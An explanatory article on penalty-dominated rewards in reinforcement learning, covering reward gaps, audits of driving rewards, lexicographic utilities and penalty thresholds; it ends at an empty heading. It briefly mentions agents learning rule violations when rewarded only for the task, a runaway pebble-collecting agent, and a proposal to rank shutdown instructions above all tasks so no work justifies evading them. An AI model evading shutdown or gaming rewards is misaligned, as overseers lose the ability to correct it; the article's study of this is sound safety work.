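# Penalty-dominated rewards in reinforcement learning: how a jump between compliant and violating outcomes affects training

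## What is a penalty-dominated reward, and why is it used?

Reinforcement learning methods train a decision-maker, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more. Engineers who want an agent to follow a rule while it does a job often use a reward that gives points for the work and subtracts a penalty for breaking the rule. A penalty-dominated reward is the extreme case, in which every outcome that breaks the rule scores below every outcome that keeps it, however good the work is, and a jump in reward separates the two groups.

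### The basic vocabulary

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard model. The environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state and gives back a reward $r$. A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal one, and its return is the sum of its rewards:

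$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. When the length of the task is known in advance, $\gamma$ can be 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices.

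A critic is a learned function that predicts return from a state, or from a state and an action. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly. In simplified form, the update after an action is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s), \qquad A = G - b.$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the parameters move. The advantage $A$ is the return that followed the action minus a baseline $b$, so an action becomes more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. Subtracting a baseline makes the update less noisy and leaves it correct on average. Reducing noise matters because the policy gradient is hard to estimate with low variance, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The usual baseline is the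 critic's prediction of the return from that state.

Language models complicate this, since the critic is typically a second model of about the same size as the policy, and it has to predict return at every token when usually only the last token receives a score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without a critic. It samples a group of $n$ answers to the same question, scores them, and computes

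$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

When each answer gets a single score, every token in answer $i$ receives the same advantage. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that when nearly all the answers are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it makes the advantages larger. In a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, with 63 right answers and one wrong, the wrong answer gets an advantage of about −7.9 and each right one about +0.13. Implementations such as the one in *OR Else* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the scores in a group are identical.

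### The gap

Let $C$ be the set of episodes that keep the rule and $V$ the set of episodes with at least one violation. The gap is the worst compliant return minus the best violating return:

$$\Delta = \min_{\tau \in C} G(\tau) - \max_{\tau \in V} G(\tau).$$

A reward is penalty-dominated when $\Delta$ is positive, meaning that even the worst compliant episode scores higher than the best violating one. This is stricter than an ordinary penalty, which might only push the best violating episode below the best compliant one.

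Suppose a warehouse robot has one shift to carry parcels across a floor and must keep out of a walkway reserved for people. If it stays out, it earns the share of parcels delivered, from 0 to 1, so a robot that stands at its charger all shift earns 0. If it enters the walkway at any point, it earns $-M$ for the shift, however many parcels it delivered. The worst compliant return is 0 and the best violating return is $-M$, so the gap is $M$. With $M = 10$, a robot that delivered every parcel but entered the walkway for a second scores 10 points below a robot that never moved. It also scores the same as a robot that ran someone over in the walkway, because the penalty depends only on whether a violation happened.

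The gap is different from the learning rate, though the two are easy to confuse because either might be called the "step size". Murphy uses "stepsize" for the learning rate, and a reward with a jump in it is a step function in the mathematical sense. The learning rate is a setting of the optimiser (*DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.000001 for the policy) and never affects which policy has the highest expected return, whereas the gap is part of how the task is scored, so changing it can change which policy that is.

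### Why designers want the jump

Some penalty is often necessary because rewarding only the task can teach an agent to commit violations, as Shen (2026) found with language-model agents in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*. That doesn't explain why anyone would want the penalty to dominate the rest of the reward.

Designers use penalty-dominated rewards mainly because many rules come with a ranking. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour et al., 2021) gives the example of a pedestrian who walks into the lane of an automated car. The car cannot avoid every collision, stay in its lane and keep above the minimum speed all at once. Almost everyone agrees that the car should slow down or change lanes, and that no amount of lane-keeping makes up for hitting the pedestrian. With a jump, the designer only has to say which rule comes first, whereas ordinary weights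 require deciding how many seconds of lane-keeping equal one collision.

Weights are also awkward to choose and defend. In *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) object that a flat weighted sum is hard to interpret and diagnose. They want a reward that preserves rank, meaning that a trajectory that satisfies more important rules always scores higher. Their reward gives a fixed bonus for satisfying each rule, and the bonuses grow exponentially with priority, so that the bonus for one rule outweighs everything the rules below it can contribute. A small term for how comfortably the car satisfies the rules separates trajectories of equal rank. With two rules and the growth factor of 2.01 from their experiments, the worst trajectory that keeps the top rule scores about 3.54 and the best one that breaks it scores about 2.51,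 which makes this a penalty-dominated reward with a gap of roughly 1.03.

Combining rules into a single reward can also reduce computation. Veer and colleagues note that planning directly with a hierarchy of $N$ rules can require solving $2^N$ optimisation problems in the worst case. Standard planners and reinforcement learning algorithms can use a single number without modification, although a strict lexicographic order (rank by the first objective and use the next only to break ties) cannot in general be reduced to one number.

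### What published driving rewards actually asked for

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked whether people who train driving policies already make crashes score worst. It reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined 10 of them closely, mostly in correspondence with the researchers behind them. The intended calculation was possible for nine of the 10 rewards.

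The first test compared a trip in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. For example, the reward published with the CARLA driving simulator gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, the crash scored 501 points, the parked car 0 and a successful trip 1,003. Other rewards had larger collision penalties, such as −10 or −100, but the points for speed added up at every time step and outweighed them. When a crash outscores a compliant episode, the gap is negative, so none of these seven rewards was penalty-dominated.

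For the other two, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. If $q$ is the probability of a crash, the break-even point solves

$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{success}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

One of the two rewards, for crossing intersections, gave +1 for arrival, −10 for a crash and −0.01 per time step. The three returns come to −1 for staying parked, 0.8 for success and −10.1 for the crash, and the break-even success rate is 0.8349. A policy that crashed on 16.5% of its trips, about one in six, would score as well as one that refused to drive. The other reward came from a system called LeTS-Drive, whose collision penalty grew with the square of the speed. Its break-even success rate was 0.9617, or a crash on about 3.8% of trips. (The article prints a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, which is a slip; the reward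 formula gives about −2,342, and that figure yields 0.9617.)

Both of these rewards are penalty-dominated. In the intersection task with its 20-second limit, the worst crash-free episode scores −1 and no crash scores above −10, a gap of 9. Under both rewards, every crash scores below every safe episode, but driving can still earn more on average than staying parked at crash rates that nobody would accept on a road, because training maximises the average. For the parcel robot, a plan that delivers everything with probability $1-q$ and ends in the walkway with probability $q$ beats standing still whenever $q$ is below $1/(1+M)$, which is 9% at $M = 10$. On a scale where the parked car earns 0 and the successful trip earns 1, $M$ is about 5 for the intersection reward and about 25 for LeTS-Drive.

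Knox and colleagues converted the break-even points into distance and got 0.11 km per collision for the intersection reward and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. They then compared all nine rewards with rough estimates for human drivers. Every reward had a higher break-even collision rate than the estimated rate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. LeTS-Drive was the strictest, and its break-even rate was still 2,000 times the teenager's. Matching the teenager's rate on LeTS-Drive's 40-metre trips would require an $M$ of around 50,000.

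The figures depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, and they use undiscounted returns, though nearly all the papers discounted future reward during training. One of the nine tasks was also a racing game, where a crash is not a serious failure. But a factor of 2,000 would still be large after sizable errors in these assumptions, and the result comparing a crash with staying parked mostly follows from how the rewards add up.

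The audit also found a likely cause of the low collision penalties. All eight research groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the trained policy behaved acceptably. Low penalties can survive this tuning because they keep the car moving early in training. Knox and colleagues consider the argument that a large penalty could make an unskilled policy learn not to drive at all and get stuck there. They answer that designers should not build a low penalty into the definition of the task, and could instead start from a competent policy or gradually raise the collision penalty to its true value.

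Later progress has been uneven. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on the design of driving rewards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in CARLA, lists many different reward terms, including a small bonus for every time step without a collision. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) comes closest to applying the lesson. It describes a reward in which no component may rise once an unsafe situation occurs, so that later gains cannot outweigh the penalty, and it uses a formal verification tool to check that property before training starts.

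Other recent rewards are far from penalty-dominated. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns +1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision. The episode continues after a crash, so a car that crashes once and then arrives scores +0.25, more than one that never moves. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting those terms alone, with 0 for a parked car, driving breaks even with staying parked when the probability of hitting a pedestrian is 62.5%. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask et al., 2026) gives 0.25 per waypoint and draws the collision penalty at random for each agent, with a surcharge for speed. At 10 metres per second, the penalty for a crash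 ranges from zero to the reward for eight waypoints. The leniency is deliberate, since the aim is to fill the simulator with diverse drivers. These individual papers are not a second audit, but they suggest that the pattern Knox and colleagues found has not disappeared.

Designers who want the priority without a fixed jump have three main options. They can smooth the penalty so that the reward changes steeply but continuously, as Veer and colleagues do by replacing each step function with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that gradient methods can follow. They can take the rule out of the reward and make it an explicit constraint, so that the agent maximises task reward subject to a limit on violations. Or they can rank the objectives, learn a separate value estimate for each, and use a lower-ranked objective only to choose between actions that are tied or nearly tied on the higher one.

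## Can a single number express "never violate, whatever the gain"?

Even when a reward scores every violating outcome below every compliant one, a policy that occasionally violates can earn more on average than one that never does, as with the two penalty-dominated driving rewards.

### Ranking outcomes and ranking policies

Take two policies for the warehouse robot. One never enters the walkway and delivers half the parcels, so its expected return is 0.5. The other delivers everything on 99% of shifts and enters the walkway on the remaining 1%, for an expected return of $0.99 - 0.01M$. At $M = 10$ that comes to 0.89, and the violating policy wins comfortably. The careful policy comes out ahead only if $M$ exceeds 49. Against a policy that violates on 0.1% of shifts, $M$ has to exceed 499. More generally, a policy that violates with probability $q$ and otherwise earns 1 beats a safe policy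 that earns $x$ whenever

$$M < \frac{1-x}{q} - 1.$$

The right-hand side grows without limit as $q$ shrinks, and a stochastic policy can have any violation rate between 0 and 1. Whatever finite $M$ the designer picks, some policy violates rarely enough to score higher than the safe one. So no finite gap can reproduce a lexicographic order (fewest violations first, then most parcels) over all stochastic policies.

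Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this for problems with several reward functions. A single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce an ordering of policies based on those functions only if some fixed weighted sum of them gives the same ordering. No such sum gives a lexicographic order, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree or always conflict.

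Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, as well as to make the right policy optimal, because training in a complex environment seldom reaches the optimum. They accept that making the right policy optimal is much easier, since some reward does this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. A finite penalty can likewise be enough to make the best policy compliant. Suppose the robot could deliver every parcel without touching the walkway, which would score the maximum of 1. A training run at $M = 10$ that has found only the two policies above will still favour the one that violates.

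### The axiom that an absolute ban breaks

Expected utility theory explains which preferences a single number can capture. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated four conditions on preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that preferences can't form a cycle. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C, whatever C is and whatever the odds. Continuity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

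Preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the expected value of some utility function ranks the lotteries in the same order. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adds a fifth condition, which fixes how much a difference between two futures shrinks when the same event precedes both. Preferences that satisfy all five can be expressed as a sum of rewards received at each step, with or without discounting.

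Continuity is the condition that fails for "never violate, whatever the gain". Let A be a shift with every parcel delivered, B a shift with half of them delivered, and C a shift with a walkway violation. Under the robot's reward, a mixture that gives A with probability $p$ and C otherwise is exactly as good as B when

$$p - M(1-p) = 0.5.$$

The solution is about 0.955 at $M = 10$, 0.99 at $M = 49$ and 0.999 at $M = 499$. A designer who means the ban literally accepts none of these, because they consider every mixture with $p$ below 1 worse than B. At $p = 1$ the mixture is A, which they prefer to B, so no value of $p$ makes them indifferent. By contrast, a finite reward always has a break-even point, because expected return varies smoothly with probability even where the reward itself jumps.

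Setting $M$ to infinity doesn't help, since an infinite loss stays infinite when multiplied by any positive probability. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who must choose among three drugs for a patient who will die without treatment. The drugs' chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and 1 in 100 million. All three have an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility theory permits the doctor to pick any of them. An infinite penalty would likewise give the warehouse robot no reason to prefer one violation in a million shifts to a violation on every shift.

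### Two numbers instead of one

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what the theory becomes without Continuity. His theorem, as restated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), is that preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if a utility made of one or more numbers represents them. Each number is averaged over the lottery separately, and the averages are compared lexicographically, so each one matters only when all the earlier ones tie. Ordinary expected utility is the case with one number.

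Hausner's theorem leaves open how many numbers a given problem needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough for a single kind of disaster. They introduce an unsafe outcome $o^{\dagger}$ and an axiom called Safety First: for any lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and any probability $\varepsilon > 0$,

$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\,p \prec q.$$

In words, any chance of the disaster makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. If Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, a safe outcome has utility $(0, u)$, where $u$ is its ordinary value, and the disaster has utility $(-1, 0)$. The first number's average over a lottery is minus the probability of disaster.

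For the robot, the careful policy scores $(0, 0.5)$ and the policy that violates on 1% of shifts scores $(-0.01, 0.99)$. The careful policy ranks higher because its first number is higher, and it would still rank higher if the other policy violated on only one shift in a billion. The order also ranks a policy that violates on 0.1% of shifts above one that violates on 1%, which an infinite penalty could not do.

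The same scheme works step by step. If an event $e$ earns reward $r(e)$ and a sequence of events $\tau$ follows, the second number becomes

$$u_2(e\cdot\tau) = (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e) + \gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau),$$

where $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the episode is safe and $\gamma(e)$ is a discount factor. A parcel delivered when the remaining shift is 99% safe counts for 99% of its value, because a violation later on would wipe it out. This matches the robot's reward, under which a shift with a violation earns nothing for its parcels.

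Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the resulting decision problem, a lexicographic Markov decision process, with a small map of coloured states and a four-step limit. Leaving a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of disaster, and the grey states give different rewards. From the green state, the best policy is to go left, where the risk is lower, despite the high reward on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally risky, so the best policy is to go right for the reward. The agent has to track both the probability of staying safe and the expected reward, since neither alone determines the best move.

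It is tempting to treat this as the same thing as a constrained MDP, which maximises expected reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. The two behave differently. Suppose the robot may violate on at most 1% of shifts. It has the careful plan, with no violations and 0.5 of the parcels, and a fast plan that violates on 2% of shifts and delivers 0.98 on average. The careful plan ranks higher because the fast one breaks the limit. Now mix each plan, half and half, with standing at the charger. The careful mixture delivers 0.25. The fast mixture violates on 1% of shifts, which the limit allows, and delivers 0.49, so it now ranks higher. The reversal breaks Independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar two-action example. (They also show that constrained problems break Continuity.)

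Under the limit, the robot does better by tossing a coin to choose between the careful and fast plans than by sticking to the careful plan. The coin toss gives a violation rate of exactly 1% and deliveries of 0.74. Optimal policies in constrained problems may have to randomise in this way, and the best policy can depend on where the agent starts. By contrast, Shakerinava and colleagues prove that finite lexicographic problems with discounting always have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

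They also compare the approaches on a route past a hazardous area. The lexicographic solution goes around the area entirely. In their illustration, a penalty on time spent in the area yields a shorter route that cuts through it. A constrained method can give either route, depending on the limit, and a limit of zero gives the lexicographic one. If every route carried some risk, a limit of zero would leave the constrained problem with no solution, but the lexicographic order would still pick the least risky route.

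### Is scalar reward enough?

These results bear on *Reward is Enough* (2021), in which David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, a single number, can account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They wrote that such a reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

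In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse the last point by treating a single reward as a list of rewards with one entry. Weighted sums cannot express a lexicographic order, and there are compromises between objectives that no set of weights will select. They also argue that keeping objectives separate has a practical benefit, because people can inspect the trade-off an agent made and change it when priorities change. They raise a safety worry about an example from Silver and colleagues, in which an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to quarry new ones, persuade people to help and found a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues find this uncomfortably close to the thought experiment of a superintelligent paperclip maker that uses up the world's resources.

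The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Silver and colleagues mainly asked which abilities could emerge from maximising reward. The fact that a single number can't represent a lexicographic order doesn't show that an agent trained on one would lack any of those abilities. Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar is enough for learning and imitation.

Mathematical results support the critics on the narrower question of which goals a scalar can express. It can express weighted combinations of objectives but not strict priorities among them. The remark about attitudes to risk also needs qualifying. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward based on the current state and action can turn the original return into any of the standard risk-averse utilities across all possible trajectories. This is possible in some environments, but the designer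 would need to know them in detail.

Researchers still disagree about whether anyone should want preferences that break Continuity. Bowling and colleagues treat the axioms as conditions of rational preference and point out that several rewards can express more than a single reward only by giving up at least one axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues defend lexicographic objectives but concede that goals that cannot be traded off may be less common in practice.

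### The objection from everyday risk

The main reason to doubt that people hold such preferences is that nearly everything carries some risk. Smith's example is a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. Suppose the drive has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone. (The article mistakenly gives 1 in 10 million, but its decimals match the figure used here.) If a death has utility $(-1, 0)$ and a headache $(0, -1)$, the drive scores $(-0.00000001, 0)$ and ranks below leaving the friend in pain. Taken literally, strict priority for human life therefore forbids driving, no matter how many headaches the trip would relieve.

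The difficulty is at least as serious for a robot. If its wheels can slip, every plan that involves moving has some chance of ending in the walkway, so the safest plan is to stay at the charger. Plans that do involve moving will also rarely have exactly the same violation probability, and parcels affect the choice only when there is a tie.

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that a defender of strict priority has three options. Forbidding any positive risk of a violation is absurdly demanding. Forbidding only certain violations makes the ban irrelevant, because almost nothing is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold and forbid any risk above it, whatever the gain, while allowing trade-offs below it.

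Huemer objects to thresholds because small risks add up. If the threshold is a 0.1% chance of a violation and the robot runs a 0.09% chance on each shift, every shift is acceptable on its own, but the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent shifts is 59%. Applying the threshold to the whole series instead would forbid almost any large activity. Huemer's own example is criminal justice, where courts using even a very cautious standard of proof will convict some innocent people over millions of trials.

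A threshold on the risk to each individual has a different problem. A 10% limit would forbid an attack with a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person, but it could permit destroying a city of a million innocent people chosen at random from ten, because each resident of the ten cities would face a risk of exactly 10%. Huemer prefers to give the rule a large finite weight $W$ and to count a probability $p$ of breaking it as $p \times W$, which is how a finite penalty enters an expected return.

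Others have tried to repair the threshold. In *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), Chad Lee-Stronach argues that strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. Smith describes the proposal as leaving sufficiently improbable outcomes out of the decision. The pharmacy trip then becomes permissible at a threshold of 1 in 50 million.

But the verdict can depend on how finely one divides up the outcomes. If the friend gets a random pill from a pile of 100 million, ten of them poisoned, the outcome "the friend gets a poisoned pill" has a probability of 1 in 10 million, which is above the threshold. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, all ten fall below the threshold and the calculation ignores the danger. If every pill counts separately, including the harmless ones, no outcomes are left to calculate with. Lee-Stronach proposes comparing each outcome's probability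 with that of the most likely one, so that they are never all ignored, but Smith shows that finer divisions can still change the verdict.

Smith's own solution is to define negligible risk by abnormality instead of probability. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need a special explanation, such as a sudden blackout. Drawing a poisoned pill at random from the pile would need no such explanation, even if each of the ten pills is treated as a separate outcome. The idea carries over quite well to the robot. A violation caused by a freak brake failure would be negligible, but one caused by a policy that picks a random action 1% of the time would not be, however the designer divides up the shift. There is still no way to estimate abnormality from training data, which record how often things happen but not how much explanation they would need.

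A more workable compromise is to allow each objective some slack. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a lexicographic planning algorithm by Kyle Wray, Shlomo Zilberstein and Abdel-Illah Mouaddib (2015) that does this. It uses lower-ranked objectives to choose among plans that are nearly as good as the best on the higher-ranked one. If the robot's safest useful plan has a violation rate of 0.02% and the slack is 0.01 percentage points, every plan with a rate up to 0.03% qualifies, and the algorithm picks the one that delivers the most parcels.

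Slack can make preferences cyclic, because being nearly tied isn't transitive. Suppose three plans have violation rates of 0, 0.01% and 0.02% and deliver 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 of the parcels, and the slack is 0.015 percentage points. In pairwise comparisons, the second plan beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third. Measuring slack from the best available plan removes the cycle, but makes the choice between two plans depend on which others are available.

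Some researchers keep the strict priority but are selective about where they apply it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) give shutdown instructions priority over every task, so that no amount of useful work can justify evading them. Non-Archimedean utilities, which include lexicographic ones, are those in which some differences in value are so large that no number of smaller ones can add up to them.

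Non-Archimedean utilities alone don't answer the everyday-risk objection, since the pharmacy example already uses them. Whether the objection applies depends on the rule chosen. Huemer allows that zero tolerance could be plausible for features that many actions have no chance of possessing, though he doubts that any widely held moral theory qualifies. Engineers are freer than moral philosophers to choose such a rule. A robot whose wheels can slip can't guarantee that it will never be in the walkway, but it can comply exactly with a ban on issuing commands to drive there. Plans that respect the ban are then tied at zero violations, so the parcels again affect which plan is chosen. A policy network that gives every action some positive probability can comply only if the forbidden commands are first removed from its options.

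## How large must the gap be?

A finite penalty is often enough to make the best policy compliant, though no finite penalty ranks every stochastic policy correctly. The smallest penalty that makes the best policy compliant is called the penalty threshold. It depends mainly on how much reward a violation can earn, how likely the violation is, and how delayed it is.

### The tie point

Suppose the reward subtracts a fixed penalty $P$ from the points for the work whenever a violation occurs. Let $R_V$ be the most that a violating plan can earn before the penalty, and $R_C$ the most that a compliant plan can earn. The two plans tie at

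$$P^* = R_V - R_C,$$

and the best plan is compliant for any larger penalty. If the warehouse robot can deliver every parcel by cutting across the walkway and half of them by going round, the threshold is 0.5. A penalty of 0.49 leaves the robot's best plan exactly where it was with no penalty at all, and a penalty of 0.51 changes it completely.

Making this reward penalty-dominated takes a larger penalty. At $P = 0.6$, the shortcut scores 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 for going round but more than the 0 for standing at the charger. The best plan is compliant, but the gap between the worst compliant plan and the best violating one is −0.4. The gap becomes positive only when $P$ exceeds 1, the difference between those two plans' scores before the penalty.

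When a plan violates with probability $q$, the expected penalty is $qP$ and the threshold becomes $(R_V - R_C)/q$. A plan that delivers everything but clips the walkway on 1% of shifts has a threshold of 50. Under the robot's usual reward, it is 49 because a violation also cancels the shift's parcels. A detector that misses some violations raises the threshold in the same way.

The penalty has to exceed the highest of these thresholds across all available plans. That maximum is finite if the problem has finitely many states and actions and at least one compliant policy. There are then only finitely many deterministic policies, and mixing one of them with the best compliant policy shrinks the extra reward and the violation probability by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With a penalty above that maximum, no violating policy can outscore the best compliant one, however rarely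 it violates. The argument can fail if the robot chooses from a continuous range of routes. Passing slightly closer to the walkway might then save time at a vanishingly small risk, and the ratio may have no upper limit.

### When the violation comes after the mistake

Discounting reduces the weight of a late penalty, which matters because the decisive mistake often comes well before the violation. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. They call such a state irrecoverable because every sequence of actions from it ends in a violation.

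Their bound applies to deterministic environments in which the reward per step lies between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays a cost $C$ at every step from then on. They also assume that a violation follows within $H$ steps of entering an irrecoverable state, whatever the agent does. The best possible outcome after a fatal mistake is then $H$ steps at the maximum reward, followed by the cost forever:

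$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H}) - C\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that avoids the mistake can stay safe forever, and the least it can earn by doing so is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$. Requiring the first quantity to be smaller than the second, and solving for $C$, gives

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

Because the agent pays $C$ at every step, the cost is equivalent to a single charge of $C/(1-\gamma)$ on entering the unsafe state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound comes to:

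| Steps from mistake to violation | Cost per step | Equivalent single charge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

In the first row, ten steps at the maximum reward are worth 9.56 after discounting. A penalty of 10.57 that arrives after those ten steps is also worth 9.56, so the two cancel and leave 0, the least that a safe agent can earn. In the last row, the penalty is about 150 times the task's maximum return of 100. The warehouse robot avoids this problem because it receives a single undiscounted score at the end of the shift, so its penalty counts in full no matter how early the mistake happened.

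The bound makes the best policy safe without making the reward penalty-dominated. At $C = 0.11$, an agent that earns the maximum for 300 steps and then violates has a return of about 95, while an agent that stays safe and earns nothing has a return of 0. But the first agent would have had a higher return if it had stayed safe at step 300. The bound works because it compares the agent's choices at each state, whereas the gap compares whole episodes that may have little in common.

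Thomas and colleagues built the bound into an algorithm called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization. It learns a model of the environment, simulates short stretches of behaviour with it, and recomputes $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They set $H$ to 10 and $\gamma$ to 0.99, and tested the algorithm on four simulated robots. Three had to run forward without falling, and the fourth had to run forward without hitting its head on the ground. They first removed the usual bonus for staying upright from three of the tasks because it would have rewarded safety indirectly.

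Over five runs per task, the algorithm matched or beat four safe-learning methods on return, with far fewer violations. Those four methods did not learn a model of the environment, which may account for part of the difference. A better comparison is the same model-based method without the penalty, which learned about as quickly but committed more violations. When the researchers fixed $C$ by hand, larger values reduced violations but slowed the growth in reward.

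Violations still happened during training, because the guarantee covers only the optimal policy. $H$ is also a guess about the environment. If the true delay is 100 steps, a penalty computed for 10 steps is about 16 times too small.

### How the task reward moves the threshold

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a closely related result for a single penalty $P$ charged at the moment of failure. They also assume deterministic dynamics and a longest time to failure, $T$, from any state that is already doomed. In continuous time, with a reward $t$ seconds away discounted by $e^{-t/\tau}$, their threshold is

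$$P^* = (R\tau - V_{\min})\,e^{T/\tau} - R\tau.$$

Here $R$ is the highest reward available in doomed states, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value the best safe controller achieves from any recoverable state. Replacing $R\tau$ with $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, $V_{\min}$ with $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ and $e^{T/\tau}$ with $\gamma^{-H}$ gives exactly the single penalty that follows from the bound of Thomas and colleagues.

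Above the threshold, every optimal controller is safe and earns as much reward as any safe controller can. Raising the penalty further does not change this, because an optimal controller that starts from a recoverable state never incurs it. Below the threshold, an optimal controller may or may not be safe, since the formula is generally an upper estimate of the penalty required.

In one example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses 1 point per second until it reaches the far end, which takes five seconds from the opposite edge. If it drives off that edge instead, it earns 1 point per second while it falls, and then breaks. The reward is deliberately perverse. The threshold is exact in this example, and with $\tau = 1$ it is about 4.4 for a one-second fall, 39 for a three-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall.

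Looking further ahead lowers the threshold only up to a point. For the one-second fall, it drops from about 27 at $\tau = 0.25$ to 4.4 at $\tau = 1$, then climbs towards 6 as $\tau$ grows. Without discounting, the robot loses 5 points by crossing the shelf and earns 1 by falling, so the penalty has to make up a difference of 6. A robot that looks further ahead gives more weight to the penalty, but also to the points it loses while crossing.

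A second example is a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. With a reward of 1 at the target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any positive penalty was enough. When the researchers rewarded the satellite for being near the target position at any speed, the required penalty rose to 111, because a satellite that flew past too fast to recover still collected points. When the reward instead subtracted points for high speed and thruster use, the required penalty was 136, because those deductions made some safe states less attractive than states where failure was already unavoidable. Heavy discounting also raised the required penalty, since $\gamma$ was 0.6 and a penalty nine steps away counted for only 1% of its value.

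Designers can use these examples to lower the threshold. Adding reward in recoverable states or subtracting it in doomed ones never raises the threshold, but doing the reverse can. Applying the penalty at the earliest sign that failure is unavoidable also helps. For the robot on the shelf, this means applying the penalty when it leaves the edge instead of when it hits the floor.

The result depends on a maximum time to failure, which many smooth physical models do not have. In these models, failure can take longer the closer a doomed state is to the boundary with recoverable states. Massiani and colleagues respond that such models often predict long delays that real systems do not show. They leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network represents the value function, because changing the network's estimate for a doomed state can also change its estimates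 for safe states.

A fixed penalty is also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk. Under a 1% limit on violations, the warehouse robot did best by choosing with equal probability between its careful plan and the fast plan that violates on 2% of shifts. No value of $M$ makes this mixture the only best choice. The fast plan scores higher when $M$ is below 24, the careful plan scores higher when $M$ is above 24, and every mixture of the two scores the same when $M$ is exactly 24. Massiani and colleagues prove the general point with a similar two-action example.

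### When actions have uncertain results

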